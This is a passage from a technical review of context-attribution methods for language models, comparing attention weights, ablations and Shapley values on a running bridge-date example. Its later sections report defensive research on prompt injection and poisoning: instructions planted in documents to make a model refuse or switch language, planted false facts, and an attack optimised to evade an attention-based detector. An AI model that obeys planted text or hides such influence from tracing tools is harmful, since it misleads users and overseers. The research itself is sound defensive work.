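The methods in this section all use the fact that heads differ, but the tests behind them support different claims.

| Work | How it selects or weights heads | What it was checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Largest weight on the token being copied | Recall after disabling the heads |
| *Reading Citations from Attention* | Largest weight on a sentence similar to the clause | GPT-4o's judgement of support |
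| *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* | Coefficients fitted to labelled tokens | Tokens of the correct answer |
| Li and colleagues | Change in output when a sentence is removed | Effects of disabling the heads |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Coefficients fitted to random ablations | Effects of removing sources |

Only AT2's scores for sources were tested against the effect of removing those sources, so AT2 is the best evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict reliance. It doesn't justify judging reliance from an ordinary heatmap, because the same attention weights predicted reliance badly on Phi-3.5-mini until ablations were used to identify which heads to trust. Ablations were used both to set the coefficients for the heads and to show that those coefficients work. Anyone who uses AT2 relies on those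 earlier ablations and assumes that the new answer resembles the answers in them.

### Limits of the weights as predictors

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two limitations of attention weights that remain even after calibration. First, the weights capture only first-order effects and miss the effects of interactions between input tokens. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant images changed the answer by altering the vectors of the question's tokens. AT2 uses only the attention from the answer's tokens, so it could easily underestimate this kind of influence.

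The second is that attention helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the token that the system picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". It would probably attend to text relevant to both words, although it can write only one.

This problem can be serious for a short answer. In the bridge example, suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.5 and "1941" a probability of 0.4, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The attention weights are fixed before the system picks, so AT2 gives passage C the same score either way. But removing C would make "1941" less likely and "1932" more likely, so a single score can't be accurate for both answers. The problem is less serious for longer answers, because the model's attention at later tokens can depend on which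 year it has written. It also matters less when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

### Fine-tuned models and unusual inputs

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data, and it would be convenient if they could keep the coefficients learned from the original model. The best evidence that they can comes from studies of single heads, including the correlation that Wu and colleagues found between base and chat models. *Reading Citations from Attention* used the head chosen for Llama-3.1-8B on LongCite-8B, a version of that model fine-tuned to write citations. The citations were 2.9 points better than with the original model, so the head evidently still worked after fine-tuning.

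This is encouraging, but it tests only whether one head still finds supporting text. AT2 depends on the relative importance of all the heads, and fine-tuning could change that even if the best retrieval head stays the same. Some heads could also change considerably despite a correlation above 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained separate coefficients for each model they tested and did not report trying them on fine-tuned versions of those models.

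The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is also limited. Dolly 15k differs from the four test datasets in source and style, but the selected examples are still summaries, information extraction and questions about a text. AT2's success there doesn't show how it would handle tables, code or a language missing from its training examples. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* reports that the ten most important heads differed significantly from one dataset to another, which gives some reason for caution. However, it also identifies a smaller group of heads that was important in all three datasets compared, and a classifier based on that group worked well on each.

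To check whether old coefficients still work for a new model or a new kind of document, a developer can take a few dozen of the new answers, remove passages, and compare the measured effects with AT2's scores. If they no longer agree, AT2 needs to be trained again. This check provides little evidence about rare inputs outside the sample, so for an unusual or disputed answer it is safer to remove passages and measure the effects directly.

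## Duplicate passages, joint evidence and prior knowledge

Removing one passage at a time measures each passage's effect on the answer while everything else stays in place. If another passage or the model's training can supply the same information, the measured effect is close to zero, even if the model used the removed passage.

### Two copies of the same passage

Suppose the retriever in the bridge example also returns passage D, an exact copy of B. Passages A and C stay in the input throughout, and the model gives "1932" these probabilities:

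| Copies in the input | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| B and D | 0.82 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| D only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either copy alone has an effect of 0.02, while removing both has an effect of 2.80. A developer who measured only single removals would conclude that the answer didn't rely on any passage. Real systems can have this problem because, as *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out, they don't necessarily filter out sentences that repeat one another.

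Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the joint effect between the copies. Passages are added to the input one at a time in a random order, each in its usual position. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise in the answer's log-probability when that passage is added. Adding B raises the log-probability by 2.77 if D is not yet in the input and by 0.02 if it is. Both orders are equally likely, so B and D each have a value of about 1.40, which together make up the joint effect of 2.80.

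The general formula for n passages is

φ(P) = Σ_S |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [ v(S with P) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of passages that leaves out P, |S| is the number of passages in S, and v(S) is the log-probability of the original answer when the input contains only those passages. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the passages in S arrive before P.

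*Shapley Context Pruning* compared the two approaches while keeping everything else the same. Leave-one-out treated a duplicated supporting sentence as a "dummy player", the game-theory term for a participant who contributes nothing. In an example designed to expose this weakness, it chose sentences almost at random. However, both approaches scored each set of sentences with a separately trained model, not with a language model's probability of an answer. The example therefore confirms that duplication can mislead leave-one-out, but doesn't show how often this affects the attribution of real answers.

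The same thing happens in systems of cooperating AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent an identical clone. Leave-one-out then failed because each removed agent's clone could do the same work.

### Cheaper ways to find duplicates

Calculating exact Shapley values takes one run for every possible set of passages, or 2ⁿ runs for n passages. Four passages take 16 runs, ten take 1,024 and 20 take more than a million, whereas leave-one-out takes 5, 11 and 21. Sampling random orders reduces the number of runs, but 100 orders of 20 passages can still take about 1,900. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation by using a measure of usefulness for which exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. Its scores reflect that measure, which may differ from the model's probability of the answer.

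A simpler check is to run the model with each passage on its own. TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, combines this with leave-one-out. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, it scores each passage by taking the larger of two numbers, which are the increase in the answer's log-probability from no passages to that passage alone and twice the leave-one-out effect. In the earlier examples, the probability of "1932" was 0.81 with B alone and 0.06 with no passages, so B and D would each score 2.60. The method takes about two runs per passage.

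ContextCite also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out, because it removes about half of the sources at a time and so sometimes removes both copies. Fitting its linear formula to the four probabilities in the table without the LASSO penalty would give B and D a coefficient of 2.23 each on the logit scale. But the formula would predict that removing one copy lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.58, when it actually falls from 0.82 to 0.80. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear formula would fail in this way when many sources contain the same information. More copies make the problem worse. With five, the other four are all missing in only one random subset in 16, so each copy's coefficient would be small.

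Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar formula but weights the subsets so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Removing the sources ContextCite identified lowered the answer's probability more than removing those Kernel SHAP identified, especially with few runs. The comparison used ordinary benchmark questions, so it doesn't show which method is better when the context contains duplicates.

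Attention may be useful here because it can mark both copies in a single run. Suppose a head gives the date in B a weight of 0.50 when there is only one copy. If the date in D has the same key, the softmax gives each date a weight of about 0.33, and both appear in the heatmap. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and it may fail in practice because the two keys can differ, since D comes later in the text and its tokens can attend to B. Even if both copies get high weights, the model may have known the date already. A developer can use the heatmap to choose which passages to remove together, then run the model once with both B and D removed to check whether the answer relied on them.

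### Passages that answer only together

Joint evidence causes the opposite problem. Suppose that instead of B, the retriever returns two passages that answer the question only when combined. Passage E states that the bridge opened in the same year as the city's opera house, and passage F states that the opera house opened in 1932.

| | Duplicates B and D | Joint evidence E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither passage | 0.05 | 0.05 |
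| Probability with only one | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Probability with both | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Effect of removing one | 0.02 | 2.80 |
| Effect of removing both | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Shapley value of each | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Leave-one-out correctly shows that the answer needs both E and F, but their effects add up to 5.60, twice the effect of removing both, so the sum overstates how much the two passages contributed. The Shapley values have the right total but are the same in both columns, so they don't show whether the answer needs a passage or the passage has a copy. Reporting the single and joint removals as well would show which passages the answer could do without.

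To distinguish duplicates from joint evidence, one can subtract the effects of adding each passage alone from the effect of adding both. The result is about −2.75 for the duplicates and 2.80 for the joint evidence. A negative result means that either passage can replace the other, and a positive one means that the answer depends on having both. Twenty passages form 190 pairs, but attention or the retriever's similarity scores could narrow down which pairs to test.

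The ContextCite paper gives an example of joint evidence. Llama-3-70B was asked to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered "Steven Wilson". ContextCite gave its three highest scores to the sentences that dated the album, listed King Crimson among the musicians Wilson had worked with, and named Wilson as the album's creator, none of which answered the question alone.

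When an answer depends on joint evidence, removing passages may reveal one that a heatmap misses. When the model is about to write "1932", its attention may go mostly to F, which contains the year. E identifies the building whose date the model needs, and that information may reach the answer through the vectors of later tokens, including F's. Bright patches on both passages would be a reason to test them as a pair, but a dark patch on E wouldn't show that the model could give the same answer without it.

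### Sentences that depend on their neighbours

Deleting a sentence can change whom a pronoun in the next sentence seems to refer to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If a model was asked who visits San Francisco and answered "Charlie", deleting the second sentence would have a large effect on that answer, although only the third sentence mentions the visits.

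That effect is real, because the model needs the second sentence to interpret the third, but it doesn't mean that the second sentence reports the visits. Attention knockout in every layer and head has the same problem, because it also stops the token "He" from taking in information about Charlie. A better test is to replace "He" with "Charlie" and then delete the second sentence. If the answer's probability now stays the same, the second sentence mattered only because it identified the person.

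Attention can help find such connections if the developer looks at the right tokens. A head that links pronouns to names might give "Charlie" a large weight when it updates "He". That would suggest keeping or deleting the two sentences together. A heatmap drawn only from the answer's position could miss the connection, because the model made it earlier, at "He".

These dependencies are worse for single words and probably less troublesome for whole passages, which more often make sense by themselves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effects of removal less accurately for words than for sentences. They suggest this is because words depend on one another more strongly, or because an answer depends on more of them.

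Later sentences in an answer can also depend on earlier ones, just as a final answer can depend on written-out reasoning. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the passage with the year of birth may not affect the second statement while the first is still in place. The developer has to attribute the first statement too, or remove the passage and have the model rewrite the whole answer.

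### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the bridge is famous and the model learned its opening date in training. It gives "1932" a probability of 0.95 with passages A, B and C, 0.93 without B, and 0.90 with no passages. Removing B has an effect of 0.02, the same as removing one of the two copies in the earlier example. But removing all the passages has an effect of only 0.05, whereas removing both copies had an effect of 2.80. Running the model without passages can therefore distinguish prior knowledge from duplicate passages.

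The small effect correctly shows that the model doesn't need B to answer "1932", so the answer doesn't rely on B in the causal sense used here. But it doesn't show whether the model used B in the original run. The model may have ignored B and recalled the date, or it may have copied the date from B and recalled it only when B was missing, and the effect would be small in either case.

Prior knowledge acts like another copy of B that nobody can delete. Shapley values don't help, because that knowledge remains in every combination of passages. The passages' values add up to just 0.05, in whatever order the passages are added. A heatmap might still highlight B, since B matches the question whether or not the model already knows the date.

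The distinction also matters to someone who wants to correct an answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the relevant value without any passages for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested. When they replaced that value in the passages with a false one, the model followed the edited passages in 191 of those 220 cases. A model may therefore follow a passage it can answer without, so a small effect from removing a passage doesn't show that correcting it would leave the answer unchanged.

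### Teaching the model some of the facts

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied this problem by controlling part of what the models knew. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity texts using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The training clearly gave the models relevant knowledge, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

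The test set, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 questions. Each comes with three segments from the fine-tuning texts and three from held-out texts. The researchers used GPT-4o to help select the segments and then to join them into one document. They applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM before and after fine-tuning, but did not apply any method that uses attention weights.

They first checked whether each method ranked the segments in the same order before and after fine-tuning. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings, and gave half of the weight to whether the top segment was the same. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. If the rankings covered the six segments, random rankings would score about 0.31, so the lowest score was barely better than chance.

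The paper treats this as a failure, on the grounds that a segment which supports an answer should keep its score when the model learns the same fact. That requirement is reasonable for corroborative attribution, but a measure of reliance should change, because the model now needs the segment less. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the answer's probability, fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors, and its scores changed only slightly.

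The second test measured whether the scores could show which segments came from the fine-tuning texts. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the researchers labelled a segment "context" if it had at least an equal share of the total score and "weights" if it had less. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they used a rule that also accounted for how well the model could answer without context. Every method was right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley with Llama-3-8B.

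This shows that a low score doesn't identify prior knowledge. However, the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly without any context, so even the held-out segments were unnecessary. A method that measured necessity perfectly might therefore give all six segments low scores and fail to separate them. The result is stronger evidence against using removal scores to trace where knowledge came from than against using them to measure reliance.

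The same pairs of models would be good for testing attention. If attention to a segment stayed the same after fine-tuning while the effect of removing the segment fell almost to zero, attention would reflect the segment's relevance rather than the model's need for it. If attention also fell, it might depend on what the model already knows. Even then, it would take a further test to show that the model had stopped using the segment.

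### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

Abbas and colleagues tried to detect when a model answered from memory without editing the passages each time. They used their edited passages only to label each claim as coming from memory or from the context, then tested how well ten methods predicted the labels. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each answered 800 questions from ASQA with five retrieved passages.

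The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to a randomly chosen claim from the context, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in predictions at the disputed token, with and without context | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
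| Effects of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

The best method compared the model's uncertainty at the disputed value, such as a date, with and without the passages. Much of its advantage came from focusing on that value, since comparing uncertainty over the whole sentence did little better than removing single passages. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507 with 64 runs per claim.

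The mean of 0.79 is somewhat optimistic. The smallest model had only six claims from memory, and without it the mean falls to 0.77. The method also requires knowing which token to examine. When it searched all the numbers in an answer instead, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. On every model, a system that flagged suspicious claims would have raised more false alarms than correct warnings.

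Abbas and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows what a model knew rather than what it used. The AUROC was only 0.651 for claims that Qwen2.5-7B could already make without passages. For these claims, removing a passage also can't show whether the model relied on the passage or on prior knowledge.

Abbas and colleagues also found that the probability and uncertainty at the disputed token, measured with the passages present, gave almost no information about whether the claim came from memory. A supporting passage makes the model confident either way. This raises doubts about attention, because an ordinary heatmap also describes only the run with the passages present. But attention weights are different from output probabilities, and the researchers did not run any method that reads attention or internal vectors. They say such methods could provide information their measurements lack.

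### Familiar documents and internal states

Yu and colleagues did examine the models' internals, with attention as a baseline. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on 250 short Wikipedia passages. They treated the half from before March 2017 as part of the models' training data and the half from after February 2018 as absent from it.

Each model continued a text once with the passage and once without it. In each selected layer, Yu and colleagues took the difference between the two runs' vectors at the last token and reduced it to a single number. A simple classifier used these numbers to predict whether the passage was old or new. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods that used only the probability of the passage's text.

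The attention baseline used the average weight from the last token to the passage in each layer. On the three models that Yu and colleagues compared, the results were:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in internal vectors | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.910 |
| Attention to the passage | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.818 |

Attention did better than the main method on Mistral. On Llama, the large gap depends on the choice of layers, since the main method scored only 0.778 in the paper's main experiment, which used 12 selected layers instead of all 32. Attention therefore contains much information about whatever separates the two groups of passages. But the classifier had to learn how to combine the layers, so the result doesn't mean a person could recognise a familiar document from its heatmap.

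It is also unclear what separates the groups. The models came out in 2024, and their training data could easily include Wikipedia pages written after February 2018, so it may contain some of the "unseen" passages. The classifier may have partly detected newer subject matter. Matching the passages by topic changed the results by no more than 0.06 on three models, but may not have removed differences in date. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's two groups of texts came from.

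Even with perfect labels, the method can't be used to establish the source of a single answer, because a model can take an answer from a document in front of it even if it saw that document in training, and can recall a fact from memory even if the document is new. Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use either the context or its memory, along with interventions on the layers that differ most. Testing attention in the same way would show whether it can be used to distinguish copying from recall when removing the passage changes nothing.

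## Tests with planted passages

Most tests of attribution methods judge them against the effect of removing passages, which favours methods that are themselves based on removal. In a test with a planted passage, the experimenter inserts a passage containing a false fact or an instruction. If the answer changes to match, the experimenter knows that the passage caused the change, without relying on any method's scores.

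### How a planted test works

In the bridge example, the experimenter could plant a passage stating that the bridge opened in 1957. The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on the original passages and record its answer, "1932".
2. Add the planted passage and run the model again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer is now "1957".
4. Give the attribution method all the passages and the answer "1957", and see where it ranks the plant.

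Without step 3, the test would penalise a method for giving a low rank to a planted passage that the model had not used. Step 1 catches answers that the model would have given without the passage.

Comparing the two runs is a kind of removal test, since the clean run is the planted run without the planted passage. But the effect is a visible change in the answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how large a drop in probability counts. If the experimenter plants several passages at once, the comparison shows only that together they caused the answer, not how much each one contributed.

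### ContextCite and planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in Wikipedia articles to make a model misbehave, for example by refusing a question or replying in another language. They wrote some of the instructions by hand and optimised others with a program. ContextCite, which scores sentences by removing random subsets of them, ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

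Some of the test sets were small. The Phi-3-mini sets had 20 handwritten cases and 22 with optimised text. The optimised cases were selected from 1,000 attempts because so few succeeded. One more miss in either set would lower that set's success rate by about five percentage points.

In one case, the planted text only added a wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player. Most of the answer came from the article, and ContextCite ranked the planted text among the top three sentences but not first. In another case, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a failure, but they also found that the model refused without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right. Running the model without the planted text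 first, and dropping cases where the response stayed the same, would have excluded this one.

### TracLLM's search

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for planted text in contexts too long for testing every combination of passages. The method scores groups of passages and discards the groups that contribute least. For example, it can narrow 50 passages down to at most five.

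1. Divide the passages into eight groups of six or seven.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer, and keep the best five.
3. Split each remaining group in half and score the halves.
4. Repeat until five single passages remain.

TracLLM runs this search with three scoring rules. The first two, described earlier, are the effect of a group alone and twice its leave-one-out effect. The third is a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest fifth of a group's measured contributions, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds little until the other parts are present. Each passage receives the highest of its three scores.

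Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two idealised situations, provided the search returns at least as many passages as are responsible. Either any one of the responsible passages is enough to produce the answer, or the model needs all of them. Real contexts can fall between these extremes, and in practice TracLLM estimates Shapley values from 20 random orders.

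### How AttnTrace handles several plants

Members of the same group later developed AttnTrace, which replaces most of this searching with attention weights. It averages the five largest token weights in each passage. *AttnTrace* notes that these large weights often fall on full stops and similar tokens, and suggests that the model gathers information about a sentence there. Ding and colleagues, in contrast, discarded isolated tokens with high weights because they were probably attention sinks.

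A model can also divide its attention among several planted passages. Suppose a model has two heads. One puts a total weight of 0.90 on the planted passages, however many there are, and the other puts 0.30 on an irrelevant passage.

| Plants in the input | Average score of each plant | Average score of the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

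With five planted passages, the irrelevant passage scores higher than any of them, although nearly all of the first head's attention still goes to the planted ones.

AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and computes attention scores for each subset separately. A subset contains two of the five planted passages on average, which in this example is few enough for them to rank first. A passage's final score is the sum of its scores divided by 30, even though it appears in only about 12 subsets. As printed, this formula favours passages that are drawn more often by chance. A passage drawn 15 times would score 25% higher than one drawn 12 times, even if both received the same attention in each subset.

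The paper also derives an upper limit on the attention any one token can receive when m tokens lead to the same answer. If their keys are identical, the limit is 1/m. If the keys differ, the limit is looser and may not fall as m grows, so the paper's measurements are more persuasive than its proof. In an experiment on HotpotQA, the highest weight on any planted token fell steadily as the researchers replaced ordinary passages with planted ones.

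### Precision, recall and running time

*AttnTrace* compares both methods with simpler ones, using Llama-3.1-8B. In the tests with false facts, the researchers planted five passages per question, each usually enough on its own to produce the wrong answer, and retrieved 50 passages. In the tests with instructions, they inserted the same instruction five times into a long document and split the text into 100-word passages.

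Every method returned five passages. Precision is the share of these that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages the method returned. The two are equal for HotpotQA, which had five planted passages. In MuSiQue, an instruction could span two passages, so about six passages counted as planted and recall could not exceed roughly 0.82.

| Method | False facts (HotpotQA), precision and recall | Seconds per answer | Instructions (MuSiQue), precision | Instructions, recall | Seconds per answer |
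|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 170.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

AttnTrace had the best precision on HotpotQA and took about a seventeenth of TracLLM's time. Its precision was also higher than TracLLM's on Natural Questions (0.96 compared with 0.89) and MS MARCO (0.89 compared with 0.78).

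Leave-one-out did badly because the five planted passages acted as duplicates, so removing any one of them had little effect. It did well in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which traces the actions of AI agents to individual sentences. The sentence it ranked highest there was a correct one in 81% of cases, although the reported scores are consistent with a test of only 16 cases.

AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, beat plain averaging on planted instructions but did worse on false facts in all three datasets. *AttnTrace* suggests two reasons: several planted passages divide the attention, and the learned coefficients don't transfer well between tasks. Divided attention affects plain averaging too, so it doesn't explain why AT2 did worse. Passage length might explain it, because AT2 normally adds up the weights in a passage, while the averaging method here used the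 mean per token. AT2 would therefore have been at a disadvantage if the false passages were shorter than the genuine ones. The passages in the instruction tests were all about the same length, so AT2 would not have had this disadvantage there.

Running the model with each passage alone performed nearly as well as TracLLM and was faster than AttnTrace, but it often misses planted passages that work only in combination. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of plants that together led GPT-4o-mini to a false answer. Running each passage alone found 36% of these plants, while TracLLM found 91%. In a similar test, AttnTrace found 99% in about nine seconds per answer. This suggests that attention can identify passages that work together, but both plants in each pair repeated the user's question, which probably made them easier to find.

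Asking a model to name its own sources is less reliable. GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the planted false passages on Natural Questions, but only 50% when the passages also contained an instruction not to cite them. AttnTrace doesn't rely on the model to name its sources.

### What the plants have in common with the answer

Planted passages are unusually easy to recognise. Each false passage in these tests was written for one question, from instructions that contained the question and the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tried a method that ignores the model's computations and returns the passages whose text is most similar to the answer. On MuSiQue, it had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, almost as good as averaged attention. Much of averaged attention's success on that dataset could therefore come from similarity between the passages and the answer.

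*AttnTrace* also used Llama-3.1-8B's attention to trace answers from closed models. With three false passages planted per Natural Questions question, the method found 97% of those behind GPT-5's answers. The planted answer appeared in 4% of GPT-5's outputs before the attack, 42% with the false passages present, and 4% again after the researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. This is useful for investigating an attack, but as in Ding and colleagues' test with another model's attention, the method must be finding the false passages from the content of the text.

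Another problem is that a model may give the planted answer even without the planted passages. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 17% of its HotpotQA outputs, compared with 68% when three passages were planted. If every question that produced the planted answer without plants also did so with them, a quarter of the apparent successes would have occurred anyway. Excluding those cases would make it more certain that the plants caused the rest. The instruction tests don't have this problem, because the planted answer never appeared in their runs without plants.

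### Trying to influence the answer without attracting attention

*AttnTrace* also reports an attempt to create text that would control the answer while receiving little attention. The researchers placed one planted passage at the end of each context and optimised extra text before or after it to make the false answer likely and keep attention to the passage low. The attack produced the false answer in 94% of cases with the extra text before the passage and 98% with it after, but AttnTrace ranked the passage first every time the attack succeeded.

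This challenge is more realistic than Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention distributions because the model computed the weights itself from the altered text. The researchers failed to hide the planted passages, which suggests that text that determines an answer tends to attract attention, at least in Llama-3.1-8B.

However, the attack minimised the average attention over all the planted passage's tokens, while AttnTrace uses only the five highest weights, so a more direct attack would have targeted those five. Positional bias may also have drawn attention to the end of the context, so the researchers should have tried placing the passage elsewhere too.

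### Edited facts and ordinary passages

A small edit to a genuine passage would be a harder test. In the bridge example, the experimenter could change only the date in passage B, from 1932 to 1935. If the answer changes to "1935", a good method should rank B first. The passage would keep its normal length and style, and it wouldn't repeat the question. No published study appears to make such edits and compare attention with removal on the same answers.

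Wang and colleagues tested a slightly similar case by changing one word of the correct answer, such as part of a name, and planting instructions to give the altered answer. TracLLM's precision was 1.0 and its recall 0.69, but there were only ten altered answers. The planted passages were still instructions, so the test shows that TracLLM can find them when the wrong answer resembles the right one, but not that it can find a subtle error in an ordinary passage.

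Abbas and colleagues edited facts in retrieved passages but did not test attention. Their edits showed whether a claim came from the passages, but not which passage it came from.

Ordinary documents can also repeat a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on long documents with text and images, using 157 facts whose locations the researchers could identify. For 41% to 56% of the items with copies, masking only the region marked as the source did not change a correct answer, but masking every copy did. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, masking a single region would have missed the dependence in 86.2% of correct answers when the fact had a copy, compared with 15.7% when it did not. Shared effects therefore also occur outside tests that plant the same claim five times, although these figures come from documents chosen to study repetition.

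Finding planted passages that strongly affect the answer is also weak evidence that a method can find passages with only a small effect. The planted passage that added a wrong detail to the answer about a pool player is closer to this case, and ContextCite did not rank it first. Experimenters could plant weaker evidence and measure how much it changes the answer's probability, but they would then be using the effect of removal as the standard again.

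For ordinary answers, Wang and colleagues used TracLLM to select one of 50 retrieved passages for each question from Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini judged that the selected passage supported the answer 77% of the time, but a passage can support an answer without the model having relied on it.

Another test used a real mistake, in which Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. TracLLM picked out the joke as the most influential of 303 comments in the discussion. However, it used Llama-3.1-8B to trace an answer that Google's model had written. A search for the word "glue" would probably also have found the comment.
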